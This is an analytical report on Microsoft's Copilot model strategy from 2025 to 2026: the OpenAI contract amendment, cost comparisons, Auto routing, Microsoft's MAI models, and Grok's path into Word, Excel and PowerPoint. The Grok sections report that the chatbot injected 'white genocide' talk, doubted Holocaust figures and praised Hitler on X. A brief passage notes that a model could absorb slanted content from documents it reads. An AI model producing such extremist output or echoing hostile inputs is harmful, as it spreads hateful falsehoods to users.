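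Neither company has published the cap on OpenAI's payments. The Information, cited by Business Chief, put it at $38 billion and estimated that it would save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. Without the cap, OpenAI would therefore have expected to pay about $135 billion. At the reported rate of 20 percent, $38 billion corresponds to sales of $190 billion, and $135 billion to sales of $675 billion. The estimated saving depends on the forecast that OpenAI will sell that much in under five years. *An Eye on OpenAI* (PitchBook, 2026) estimated that OpenAI would reach the cap around 2028, in which case Microsoft's income from the revenue share would stop well before the date in the contract.

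Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, called the predictability of the payments "a real positive". But if these estimates are right, Microsoft gave up most of the money it might have collected in exchange for that predictability. The revenue share is only part of what Microsoft earns from OpenAI. In the year to June 2026, it booked $24.1 billion from OpenAI in total (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*).

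| | January 2025 | From 28 October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Through 2030; later models at risk after AGI | Exclusive until AGI; access through 2032, including models after AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Clouds that can run OpenAI's API | Azure only | Azure only, except for US national security customers | Any |
| OpenAI's purchases of computing | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | No first refusal; OpenAI commits to another $250 billion of Azure | Azure is the "primary" cloud |
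| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Yes | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 regardless of AGI, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | Yes | Yes | None |
| Bar on other companies' models in Copilot | None known | None known | None known |

### Whether the licence is royalty-free

On Microsoft's earnings call of 29 April 2026, two days after the companies announced the amendment, Nadella told an analyst that the company had "a frontier model, royalty free", with rights until 2032, and added that "we fully plan to exploit it", according to Microsoft's transcript (2026). Hood tied the royalty-free description to the end of the revenue share. Earlier in the call, while explaining how Microsoft protected its margins on AI, she had said that technology from its partnerships was "obviously free to us for a long time". Directions on Microsoft (2026) also took Nadella to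 mean that Microsoft no longer owed OpenAI a share of revenue.

Under the joint statement, Microsoft will no longer pay a revenue share, and the two top executives told investors that this makes the licence royalty free. The statement does not contain the words "royalty free", but this is good evidence that Microsoft now pays no fee based on how much it uses or sells OpenAI's technology under the licence. Microsoft did give something in return for the licence, since it had invested billions in OpenAI and had just given up exclusivity.

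It is less clear whether the amendment made Copilot cheaper to run. Bloomberg Law described the old payments as a share of revenue from OpenAI products that Microsoft resold on its cloud. If the payments covered only those sales, Microsoft had never owed OpenAI anything per Copilot seat, and Copilot's costs did not change in April. If they also covered some Copilot revenue, each seat became more profitable. The companies have not said which is right or disclosed how much Microsoft used to pay.

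### The cost of a licensed model and a bought one

When Microsoft runs an OpenAI model under its licence, it pays for the chips, the electricity and the data centre. When Copilot sends a request to Claude, Anthropic runs the model and charges Microsoft for the answer. Anthropic's price normally has to cover its computing, part of the cost of training the model, and some profit. Microsoft also helped pay to train OpenAI's models, but through its investment, and that cost does not rise with each question a user asks.

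Model makers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages a little less than a word. Suppose a typical Copilot request contains 20,000 tokens, mostly from the files and emails that Copilot adds, and the answer contains 1,000. If an outside maker charges $3 per million tokens it receives and $15 per million it produces, the request costs 6 cents and the answer 1.5 cents, for a total of 7.5 cents. Suppose also that Microsoft can run a comparable licensed model for a third of that, or 2.5 cents.

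Directions on Microsoft reported in April 2026 that many customers were paying 20 to 40 percent less than Copilot's list price of $30 a month. A 30 percent discount would leave Microsoft $21. The table shows how much of that would remain after model costs for a user who makes 200 requests a month (about ten each working day) and for one who makes 400.

| Model used | Cost at 200 requests | Left from $21 | Cost at 400 requests | Left from $21 |
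|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed model only | $5 | $16 | $10 | $11 |
| Bought model for one request in five | $7 | $14 | $14 | $7 |
| Bought model only | $15 | $6 | $30 | −$9 |

Apart from the subscription price, these are round numbers chosen for illustration, and they leave out everything else Microsoft spends on Copilot. But they show why the division of requests matters so much. Sending a fifth of the lighter user's requests to the outside model costs Microsoft an extra $2 a month, which would come to $720 million a year across 30 million such users. Sending all their requests would cost an extra $3.6 billion a year.

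Under a flat fee, a heavy user could cost Microsoft more than the customer pays. In this example, that would take 280 requests a month with a bought model and 840 with a licensed one. Cowork's usage-based billing lets Microsoft pass some of the cost of heavy use on to the customer.

Microsoft's accounts show some sign of this pressure. The company told investors in July that the gross margin of the division that includes Office had slipped slightly as people used Copilot more. It did not separate the cost of running OpenAI's models from the cost of buying Claude.

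The licence also lets Microsoft keep the savings when it runs a model more efficiently. Microsoft said in July that it had quadrupled the throughput of Copilot's workloads since the start of the year. If the same machines handle four times as much work, the computing cost of each unit of work falls by about three quarters. Microsoft was also running OpenAI's models on Maia 200, a chip it designed itself, which it said gave 30 percent better performance per dollar than the latest other hardware in its data centres. Microsoft can also change how the models work. In April Nadella said such changes had made Researcher faster and more accurate by matching the amount of reasoning to the complexity of the question. When Anthropic finds a cheaper way to run Claude, Microsoft benefits only if Anthropic lowers its price.

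Despite these advantages of the licensed model, the bought model can be the better choice for some requests. On the assumptions above, three attempts with the licensed model cost as much as one with the bought model, so the bought model can be worth its higher price if it gets a difficult spreadsheet right the first time. A small model from an outside maker may also cost less per answer than a large one that Microsoft runs under licence. Microsoft's interest in using its own smaller models for common Excel tasks suggests that GPT is expensive to run.

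The shortage of computing capacity also makes the licensed model more expensive than it looks. Hood said in April that demand for Azure exceeded what Microsoft could supply, and that the company had to divide new capacity between Azure customers and its own applications. Microsoft cannot rent out a chip while using it to answer Copilot requests. If an Azure customer would have paid 6 cents for the machine time in the example, the licensed answer costs Microsoft 6 cents in lost sales, which makes it only 1.5 cents cheaper than the bought one instead of 5. Sending a request to Claude on Amazon's or Google's machines leaves Microsoft's own chips free.

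Auto mode has to balance these costs against quality and speed for most of Copilot's requests. Millward reported that Nadella said in October that such routing makes models compete for every prompt. OpenAI's models have a cost advantage if Microsoft counts only its own spending on computing, and a smaller one if it also counts the rent it forgoes. Microsoft has not explained which it does.

Microsoft has also not disclosed what it spends to run GPT for a typical request, or the prices it pays Anthropic and xAI, which may be well below what other customers pay. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can calculate the real cost gap. Microsoft's costs for OpenAI's models are also no longer limited to computing under the licence, because since July 2026 Copilot has also called GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's API. Microsoft presumably pays OpenAI in some form for serving those requests, even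 if it owes nothing for the right to use the model.

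## May to August 2026: three suppliers compete for first place in Copilot

The trade press reported that Copilot's default model changed from OpenAI's GPT to Anthropic's Claude in May 2026 and back to GPT in July. Microsoft also began using one of its own models in Excel. Users who never opened the model menu in the Office apps would have noticed little of this, because the menu stayed on Auto throughout.

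### What happens when the user picks nothing

"Default" can mean several things in Copilot. An administrator's setting may be on by default, which lets Copilot send requests to a supplier unless someone turns the setting off. The menu's default entry is Auto, which chooses the model for each request and therefore which supplier gets the work.

In December 2025, Copilot Chat used GPT-5 by default, and Auto decided only how long the model should think before answering, according to Microsoft's *GPT-5 Mode selector adds Auto, Instant, and Thinking modes* (2025). In Excel, Auto came to choose between suppliers as well. When Excel's model menu offered GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, Microsoft's Excel team wrote that it wanted a system that could "make the right model choices on your behalf". PowerPoint's menu also started on Auto when it arrived in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Choose your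 AI model when editing presentations in PowerPoint* (2026). In its guidance for Cowork, Microsoft advises users to leave the menu on Auto most of the time.

Most users seem to leave the choice of model to Auto. Nadella's October figure of 90 percent in auto mode counts queries rather than people, so we can't tell from it how many users ever choose a model. But it does mean that a place in the menu brings a supplier few queries by itself. A supplier that wins half of the queries in which users choose a model, and none of the rest, answers 5 out of every 100, while half of Auto's queries would give it 45.

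Office Watch's *Claude’s Opus 5 model in Microsoft 365 apps* predicted, without offering data, that most people would stick with one model, probably the most powerful. It advised readers to avoid Auto, arguing that users don't know which model will answer and that Microsoft is likely to choose the cheapest. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) names models that Auto uses in GitHub Copilot, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, and lists cost among the things it optimises. Microsoft's guidance for Excel and Cowork is vaguer, saying that Auto tries to pick the best model for the task, so Office Watch's claim is hard to check.

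### Claude in Excel and PowerPoint

IDM reported that Claude became the default model for Copilot in Excel and PowerPoint in May, with Word to follow. It was referring to the administrator setting that took effect on 4 May for customers in the EU, EFTA and the UK. Microsoft's documentation describes the setting as allowing the apps to "use Anthropic models by default when generating or refining content", which supports IDM's reading.

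Other evidence suggests a smaller change. In the notice to administrators that itelio reproduced, Microsoft promised that Anthropic's models would be available from that date, subject to Anthropic's capacity. It added that nothing would change for organisations that had already enabled Anthropic as a subprocessor. Anthropic had been enabled for most commercial customers outside Europe since January, and a new worldwide default model would have affected them too. In June, *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude* (Berry, 2026) still described OpenAI's GPT models as Copilot's default.

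The most likely explanation is that Microsoft allowed Auto to use Claude in Europe. European users who did not choose a model could now have an Excel request answered by Claude, outside the EU Data Boundary. For most users elsewhere, nothing changed that month. Auto may already have favoured Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, in which case IDM was effectively right. Microsoft did not disclose how Auto divided requests between models.

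Claude's position was much clearer in Copilot Cowork and in the AI features of SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage and sharing service. According to Berry, both used Claude by default in June and offered no menu. Neither worked if an organisation had disabled Anthropic.

### Microsoft's own models

On 2 June Microsoft announced seven models of its own, for reasoning, code, images, speech and transcription. Mustafa Suleyman runs Microsoft AI, the division that develops the MAI models. In *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026), he gave the long-term aim as "self-sufficiency for Microsoft and our partners".

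The flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them for each token, which makes it much cheaper to run than its full size suggests. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* reports that the model scored 97.0 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and matched Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. In a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1's answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

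Those are good results for a model of this size, but the Claude models used for comparison were soon out of date. By the time Microsoft opened MAI-Thinking-1 to developers in a public preview in August, Copilot already offered Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

A much smaller model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, mattered more for Office. It uses 5 billion parameters at a time, and Suleyman described it as comparable to Haiku, Anthropic's small model, but cheaper. Microsoft first trained it to write code for GitHub Copilot, then trained a copy further in a simulated Excel environment. The copy learned to use Excel's tools and carry out multi-step spreadsheet work through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and gradually shifts towards whatever scored well.

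In June Suleyman wrote that a version tuned for Excel matched GPT 5.4 and was up to ten times more efficient. By late July the model was answering real requests. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* reported that, based on user feedback, it was on a par with GPT-5.6 "for the most common tasks".

User feedback is a weak test of a spreadsheet because someone may be satisfied with a tidy formula that leaves out the last row of the data. Microsoft AI also did not list the most common tasks, which are probably among the easier ones, so we can infer little from the result about difficult workbooks.

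Suleyman (2026) argued in *Optimizing the frontier* that most work does not need the best general model, as long as the system can pass the hardest tasks to one. Microsoft's argument therefore doesn't require the small model to handle difficult workbooks. Suleyman's example was a Microsoft security product in which a small MAI model handles up to 90 percent of tasks and GPT 5.4 handles the rest.

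Suppose Excel requests divide the same way, and the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one for the same request. Suppose also that a hard request takes five times as much work as an easy one. If it costs $1 to answer an easy request with the large model, then 100 requests cost:

| How Copilot answers 100 requests | 90 easy requests | 10 hard requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model for everything | $90 | $50 | $140 |
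| Small model for the easy requests | $9 | $50 | $59 |
| The same, but one easy request in ten needs a second attempt with the large model | $18 | $50 | $68 |

The saving is 58 percent without the second attempts and 51 percent with them. The prices are invented, but both figures are near the bottom of the range Suleyman reported for Microsoft's own products, where MAI models in many cases cut chip costs by 50 to 90 percent. In PowerPoint, he said, an MAI image model saved up to 84 percent compared with OpenAI's. The table leaves out the time a user loses on a wrong answer, which for an accountant may be worth far more than the computing.

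The small model can also run on Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips, which frees the newest ones for Azure customers or for larger models.

On 7 July Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with Microsoft's strategy, reported that Microsoft was relying more on MAI because it was increasingly worried about the cost of the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (2026) relayed the report and noted that Microsoft had said its own models were less sophisticated than the leading ones. The menu in Excel continued to offer both suppliers' models, so "ditching" overstates the change, at least in Excel.

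Copilot's model menu in Excel did not offer MAI, Microsoft's own model. Office Watch's *Which Copilot Model Should You Use in Excel?* listed five choices that summer: Auto, two versions of GPT and two of Claude. The menu it showed after Claude Opus 5 arrived had no MAI model either. Presumably, then, Auto sent requests to MAI when users did not pick a model themselves. Microsoft AI said in July that it was training similar models for Copilot Chat, Outlook and PowerPoint.

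### GPT-5.6 becomes the preferred model

Two days after the Bloomberg report, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6 is now the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) described the model family as preferred in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Chat and Cowork.

Tarre and IDM both treated "preferred" as meaning "default". But according to Quartz, Microsoft told users only that Copilot might select GPT-5.6 when it suited the task, or that they could choose it themselves where the menu offered it. If a user didn't pick a model, Auto still chose one. Auto may have started using GPT-5.6 unless there was a reason not to, or "preferred" may have meant little more than "recommended". OpenAI would get much more work in the first case.

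As IDM pointed out, Microsoft had not said whether it would reverse the May defaults in Excel and PowerPoint. It also had not said how the preferred model would fit with the menu in Copilot Chat. If the May change only allowed the use of Claude, there was nothing to reverse. Calling GPT-5.6 "preferred" also didn't prevent Microsoft from using MAI, and a router that weighs cost could well have sent most Excel requests to MAI.

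Around 7 July, the names of GPT versions disappeared from the Copilot Chat menu for some users, leaving Auto, Quick Response, Think Deeper and, in some organisations, Claude Opus. The names were back for at least some of them by the next day, according to Collab365's *Copilot Chat model picker swaps GPT names*. Collab365 thought Microsoft was steering people towards a style of response instead of a brand of model.

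In the July announcement, Microsoft's preferred model in Cowork came from OpenAI, even though Microsoft had built Cowork with Anthropic. Four months earlier, in *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI* (Kahn, 2026), Jared Spataro, who leads marketing for Microsoft's AI products for work, said that Cowork used Claude for its reasoning and the same "agentic harness" as Anthropic's own product. A harness is the software that lets a model use tools and limits what it may do with them.

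This supports Nadella's claim that every model is substitutable, but only a comparison of the two models on the same long tasks would show whether the switch made Cowork any worse.

### OpenAI becomes a subprocessor

In July Microsoft gave Copilot a second route to GPT, through OpenAI's own servers, and OpenAI became a subprocessor, as Anthropic had in January.

According to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), the new setting was off on 9 July, and Microsoft would turn it on for eligible customers on 24 July unless an administrator had selected "No users". Administrators had 15 days to object, half the time between Anthropic's switch appearing in December and taking effect. Those who refused could still use the OpenAI models that Microsoft ran on Azure, but might lose some Copilot features.

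Before 24 July, Copilot's requests to GPT stayed on Azure. From that date, they could go to OpenAI's servers unless the administrator had refused. Users on Auto could not see the change.

Microsoft said the change would get new OpenAI models to customers sooner. GPT-5.6 was also coming to Azure, though Microsoft warned that its availability there might differ from one part of Copilot to another. Before Microsoft can serve a new model itself, it has to install it, test it and find enough chips to run it. Copilot can use the model through the API in the meantime. The API may also have given Microsoft extra capacity, although the notice to administrators did not give that as a reason.

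The new route makes Microsoft a little more reliant on OpenAI, because an outage at OpenAI or a dispute between the companies could cut off access to the models behind the API. The risk is limited as long as Microsoft also has the same model on Azure. It is greatest in the first days after a release, in any feature where the Azure version isn't ready.

### Claude Opus 5 and the "king of the hill"

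Copilot gained three outside models in just over three weeks. Claude Sonnet 5 arrived on 2 July and GPT-5.6 a week later. According to Microsoft's list of announcements, Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July, the day Microsoft was due to turn on the OpenAI setting.

By August, Opus 5 had reached some menus but perhaps not all. Digital Pakistan reported that Microsoft was adding it to Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Chat, Cowork and Copilot Studio. Office Watch found it in Excel, while Word and PowerPoint still had Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. A gradual release would explain the difference. Microsoft presented Opus 5 as another choice, and GPT-5.6 apparently kept its label. Users who didn't choose a model would therefore have got Opus 5 only if Auto selected it.

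Spataro had explained in March why Microsoft uses several suppliers. "Every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill," he told Kahn, adding that customers wanted a platform that saved them from switching vendors each time. July's releases were consistent with that pace, although a new release doesn't always take the lead. If the lead does change that often, a company that commits to one supplier will spend much of the year without the best model.

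That reasoning explains the use of Claude and GPT, but not of MAI, which Microsoft put into Excel because it was cheap and good enough. Suleyman's July essay also argued for having several models because any one of them "could disappear" after a security incident, a policy dispute or a geopolitical shift. A mild example had just occurred with GPT-5.6, which only a small number of government-vetted partners could use until the US Commerce Department finished evaluating it that month, according to Quartz.

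Berry expected the choice of model to matter less to customers as the models became more alike, and expected Microsoft to increasingly choose for them. Customers would then no longer depend on OpenAI in particular, but they would depend more on Microsoft, which would select the model and set the price. Berry advised organisations to watch for that shift and for new usage charges on top of Microsoft's per-user fee.

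## May 2025 to September 2026: Grok moves from Azure to Word, Excel and PowerPoint

Grok reached Word, Excel and PowerPoint almost sixteen months after Microsoft first offered it to customers. In between, Microsoft sold developers access to it on Azure, added it to GitHub Copilot and let organisations build agents with it in Copilot Studio. Each release gave Grok a different set of users, and the rules protecting their data differed between products. Nothing suggests that Microsoft planned these releases as steps towards Office.

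### Grok on Azure

Microsoft added Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 Mini to Azure's catalogue on 19 May 2025, at its Build developer conference. Customers could try them free for two weeks, according to Microsoft (2025). The same day, GitHub added Grok 3 to GitHub Models, a free playground separate from GitHub Copilot, and suggested using the model to extract data, write code and summarise text (GitHub, 2025).

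Microsoft ran the Azure models in its own data centres. Nadella said they came with the same guarantees as OpenAI's tools, according to Profit's *Microsoft adds AI rivals xAI, Meta to Azure model lineup* (2025). This was probably the most cautious arrangement for data protection that Grok has had at Microsoft, since xAI did not need to receive customers' prompts.

Vaidyaraman Sambasivam, a head of product at Azure AI, wrote that adding Grok showed support for an open ecosystem "rather than relying on a single model provider", a line quoted in TechRepublic's *Microsoft Adds Musk’s Grok Models to Azure AI Foundry, Risks OpenAI’s Disapproval*. Azure already offered hundreds of models, but Copilot still relied on a single provider.

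In the week before Build, Grok answered unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network, with talk of "white genocide" in South Africa, according to AFP's *Microsoft strikes deal with Musk to host Grok AI* (2025). Tom's Guide's *Microsoft and xAI's Grok partner up* reported that it also cast doubt on Holocaust statistics. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. In a recorded conversation with Nadella for the conference, Musk said xAI's models aimed at truth but there would always be some mistakes.

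In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler in replies on X, shortly before xAI released its next model, Grok 4. xAI apologised and said an update to the software around the underlying model had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users.

Microsoft took more time with Grok 4 than with Grok 3. Nadella had pushed to get Grok 3 onto Azure in time for Build, and earlier that year had hurried engineers to add R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (Warren, 2025) reported that by August, Microsoft was bringing in Grok 4 cautiously, starting with a private preview. Microsoft made the model generally available on Azure in September. Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* praised its performance but added that "performance alone isn’t enough" and stressed safety and control.

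The Grok 4 episode is the clearest known case of Grok's behaviour on X affecting its progress at Microsoft, and some evidence that Microsoft's checks can delay a release.

### Grok in GitHub Copilot

Grok first became a choice inside a finished Microsoft product in August 2025, when GitHub, which Microsoft owns, added a programming model called Grok Code Fast 1 to GitHub Copilot. GitHub's *Grok Code Fast 1 is rolling out in public preview* (2025) described a preview for paying users of one code editor, Visual Studio Code. Company administrators had to allow the model before employees could use it. Individual users could turn it on by selecting it and confirming a prompt. GitHub charged nothing extra for it until 10 September.

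In October the model left preview, and GitHub extended it to its website, its mobile app and several other code editors, but company administrators still had to opt in (GitHub, 2025).

xAI ran the model on its own systems, unlike Grok 3 on Azure. It did so under a "zero data retention" policy, according to GitHub's documentation, which means that xAI undertook not to keep what users sent or what the model wrote back.

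GitHub depended on xAI's servers to run Grok Code Fast 1. On 21 January 2026, more than 90 percent of requests to the model failed for well over an hour because of a fault at an outside provider, according to GitHub's *Copilot Chat* (2026). The other models kept working, so GitHub Copilot's users could switch to GPT or Claude, but GitHub had to wait for the provider to fix Grok.

GitHub dropped the model altogether in May. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Grok Code Fast 1* (2026), published on 8 May, gave users one week to switch to another model. GitHub had brought the deprecation date forward because xAI was retiring the model, and it suggested GPT-5 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 as replacements.

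Microsoft's licence lets it keep running an old OpenAI model after a newer one comes out. But when xAI switches off a model that only xAI runs, Microsoft's customers lose the model and any habits or prompts they have built around it, and a week gives them little time to test a replacement.

Grok returned to GitHub Copilot in July 2026 with Grok 4.5, followed by Grok 4.6 in August. Both were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Grok 4.5 accepted text and images and could take in up to 500,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of several long books. In GitHub's internal tests, it did well at coding tasks in the terminal, where programmers type commands, and especially at using several tools at the same time. GitHub found Grok 4.6 particularly good at longer tasks that needed sustained reasoning and tool use.

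GitHub charged for both by usage, at xAI's list price, and left them off by default for companies. xAI ran them under the same zero-retention policy as before, according to a copy of GitHub's documentation.

The tests have some bearing on Excel, where Copilot also uses tools to work through long tasks. A model that loses track halfway through a programming task would probably lose track of a large workbook too. But GitHub's announcements contained no scores, and mistakes are easier to catch in code than in most office work. Code often fails visibly when it is wrong, and programmers write tests to catch other errors. If Grok puts last year's margin in a memo by mistake, the memo will look as finished as a correct one, and there is usually no test to catch the error.

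### Grok in Copilot Studio

On 19 February 2026 Microsoft added Grok 4.1 Fast to Copilot Studio as a preview for customers in the United States. The model produced only text. An organisation could make it an agent's primary model, which selects the agent's steps and tools. Microsoft's *More choice, more flexibility* recommended the model for work with a lot of context and many tools.

xAI's terms governed customers' data instead of Microsoft's, according to Microsoft's *xAI Grok 4.1 Fast now available in Copilot Studio for US customers* (2026), a notice to administrators. Microsoft had moved Claude off the same kind of terms only six weeks earlier. Customers who had hesitated to sign a separate contract with Anthropic had at least as much reason to hesitate over one with xAI.

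Microsoft left the model off by default, so if an administrator did nothing, people building agents saw no change and existing agents worked as before. Microsoft also said it was evaluating whether the model was ready for other regions.

At first, administrators could allow or block xAI only for the whole organisation. From late April they could limit it to specific users or groups, according to Microsoft's notice. Topedia's *Granular access control for third-party AI model providers in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) gives a maximum of 999 users and groups for each supplier. A bank, for example, could let a dozen analysts try Grok and block it for everyone else. But the setting covered all of a supplier's models, so the bank could not allow only some versions of Grok.

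### xAI's own Excel add-in

In July 2026 xAI offered Grok directly to Excel users through an add-in, a program from another company that runs inside an Office app. Hale (2026), in *SpaceXAI has built a Microsoft Excel Grok plug-in, for some reason*, called Grok the latest AI assistant to get one. The title suggests that Hale saw little demand for it.

With an add-in, Microsoft supplies Excel and the means of connecting to it. xAI supplies the rest, including the model, its instructions and the safeguards. Users deal with xAI, normally under its terms, and don't need a Copilot licence. xAI was therefore offering a small rival to Copilot in Excel seven weeks before it became one of Copilot's suppliers.

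xAI would have learned from the add-in whether Excel users wanted Grok, but not how Grok would perform with Copilot's instructions, tools and company data.

### The September 2026 preview

Microsoft announced Grok's arrival in Copilot on 12 September 2026, in a post called *Expanding model choice in Copilot with Grok*. Nadella wrote "Welcome Grok!" on X, as Punto Informatico reported in *Grok arriva in Word, Excel e PowerPoint, ma l'Europa resta fuori*.

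To use Grok in the preview, a person needed a Copilot licence and a place in the Frontier program, which either the person or the organisation could join, according to Shintaku. An administrator also had to turn on the xAI setting, and the customer had to be outside the EU, EFTA and the UK. Even then, Grok might not appear at once because Microsoft was releasing it in phases. Quickenden expected the release to begin in the United States.

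Reports differ slightly on who could take part. Punto Informatico said the first users had consumer accounts enrolled in Frontier, while Quintet referred to business users. The licence and the administrator's switch suggest they were business customers.

Grok worked only in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, not in Copilot's general chat. Shintaku wrote that chat and other uses would have to wait until Microsoft had evaluated them. Microsoft said it wanted to learn how customers used Grok in ordinary work. The company would consider feedback, usage and how well Grok fitted the product before extending it further, according to The News International's *Microsoft adds grok models to Copilot across Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (2026).

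The main change was contractual. Microsoft added xAI to its list of subprocessors, so its Product Terms and Data Protection Addendum, which had not covered Grok in Copilot Studio in February, covered Grok in Word. The change came within about three months of June, when Microsoft's documentation still grouped xAI with the French company Mistral as makers of models that customers could "connect to", and listed Anthropic separately as a subprocessor.

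According to the same documentation, a company must pass an assessment of its security, privacy and compliance before becoming a subprocessor. It may use customer data only to provide the service Microsoft hired it for, and Microsoft continues to monitor it.

xAI presumably still ran the model. Microsoft had shown on Azure that it could run Grok in its own data centres, but if it were doing so for Copilot, it would have had little need to list xAI as a company that handles customer data. Quintet also reported Microsoft's assurance that administrators would keep control over data "processed by SpaceXAI models".

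Shintaku warned readers not to confuse the new arrangement with the older instructions for connecting Copilot Studio to xAI, which were still online. An administrator who found those instructions first could easily have concluded that Grok in Word lacked Microsoft's protections, or that the new protections also covered agents built earlier in Copilot Studio.

The table compares the terms at each release.

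| Release | Model | Who ran it | Terms for customer data | Initial setting for organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, May 2025 | Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini | Microsoft | Same guarantees as OpenAI's tools on Azure | Developers chose it from a catalogue |
| GitHub Copilot, August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | xAI | Zero data retention by xAI | Off |
| Copilot Studio, February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | xAI's terms | Off |
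| xAI's Excel add-in, July 2026 | xAI's choice | xAI | Normally xAI's terms | Separate installation |
| GitHub Copilot, July and August 2026 | Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 | xAI | Zero data retention by xAI | Off |
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint, September 2026 | Version not named | Presumably xAI | Microsoft's terms, with xAI as subprocessor | Off |

### Which Grok it was

Microsoft did not name the version of Grok, and Copilot's menu listed it only as "Grok". Punto Informatico wrote that the model was very probably Grok 4.6, which xAI had announced a little over a month earlier, but could not confirm this.

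Copilot might not have used Grok 4.6 for long. According to Quintet, xAI had planned to release Grok 4.7 that same week, until Musk postponed it on 11 September. If Microsoft switched versions, customers would still see the same name in the menu. The administrator's setting would not distinguish between the versions either, if it still worked by supplier as it had in April.

If a finance team spent two weeks checking how Grok handles its month-end workbook before letting staff rely on Grok, the results would hold only for the version it tested. GitHub names each version of Grok and asks company administrators to approve it separately, while for Office, Microsoft asked for one decision about xAI.

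Leaving out the version number also has some advantages. Most people who write letters in Word don't need to know whether they are using 4.6 or 4.7, and Microsoft can fix a fault by changing the version without asking millions of users to do anything. But a company could reasonably want the number in its records, even if it isn't in the menu.

### Grok under Microsoft's instructions

On X, Grok is known for jokes and provocation. Windows Central's *Grok is now in Microsoft Copilot* said users shouldn't expect this in Word, because a subprocessor's model works under Microsoft's standing instructions and its safeguards for business customers. Anderson (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Brings Grok Into the Fold*, attributed much the same assurance to Microsoft, though the article's headline said the fit "still feels off".

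The claim about tone is plausible because a language model takes its manner largely from the instructions it receives at the start of a conversation. Almost any current model will write a brief, businesslike summary if told to. On X, Grok gets its instructions from xAI and responds to public posts by people who are often trying to provoke it. In Excel, it gets Microsoft's instructions and a workbook, and the user usually wants correct figures.

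xAI's explanations of the two scandals in 2025 make the case for Copilot stronger. In May it blamed altered instructions, and in July it blamed the software that fed X posts to the model. Copilot uses neither. If xAI was right about the causes, Microsoft had removed both of them before Grok wrote a word in Office.

But xAI had an interest in explanations that didn't blame the model, and those explanations are only partly reassuring. A bad instruction causes a scandal only if the model follows it, and a model that readily picks up extremist views from the posts it reads might also pick up something unwelcome from a document. Copilot's models read many documents, some from outside the customer's company. Microsoft's filters could catch an openly offensive sentence, but they would have more trouble with a slanted, politely worded summary of a news article.

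xAI's add-in lacks this layer. If a company allows Grok in Copilot and also lets staff install the add-in, they can use Grok in Excel in two ways, with different instructions and probably different data terms. Blocking one may not block the other.

### The investigations in Europe

The most serious complaints about Grok in 2026 were that people on X had used it, around the turn of the year, to make sexualised images from photographs of women and, in some cases, children. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. The European Commission opened another that month under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission began an inquiry into the use of personal data.

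These cases involved an image generator on a public social network. Nothing in the reports on the Copilot preview suggests that Microsoft was offering that tool in Office. The News International described Grok as helping users write documents, evaluate spreadsheets and build presentations, and Grok 4.1 Fast in Copilot Studio could not make images. The same abuse therefore seems unlikely in Word.

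The episode is still relevant to a customer choosing a supplier, because xAI released a tool whose misuse was fairly predictable and tightened the restrictions only after a public outcry. Microsoft can put its own safeguards around Grok, but it relies on xAI to train the model and report problems honestly.

Microsoft gave no reason for leaving Europe out of the preview. The sentence Quickenden quoted states only that Grok would not be available to Frontier customers there. Apart from the geographic overlap, there is no evidence that the investigations led to the exclusion. In January, Microsoft had left Claude off by default in exactly the same countries, and Claude was not under investigation for anything similar.

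The preview was open to more countries than Grok in Copilot Studio had been at launch. Companies in Canada or Japan could not use Grok 4.1 Fast in Copilot Studio in February, but the September announcement did not exclude them.

### Microsoft's safety review and the missing tests

Microsoft said that models go through testing, safety validation and Responsible AI reviews before it offers them to customers, according to Quintet. Responsible AI is Microsoft's name for its internal rules on matters such as fairness, safety and privacy.

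This statement covers every model and does not mention Grok's history. Microsoft had said much the same in February, when it wrote that all models in Copilot Studio go through security, safety and quality evaluations. It published no results with the September announcement, so customers could not see what it had tested, how often Grok had failed or what it had changed in response. The separate assessment of subprocessors does not provide this information, because it covers how a supplier handles data, not the quality of what its model writes.

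The best reason to take the review seriously is that Microsoft kept Grok 4 in a private preview in 2025, soon after the Hitler affair. The limits on the 2026 preview are also consistent with Microsoft wanting to see more before committing itself, though it often starts new features in the Frontier program, as it did with Claude.

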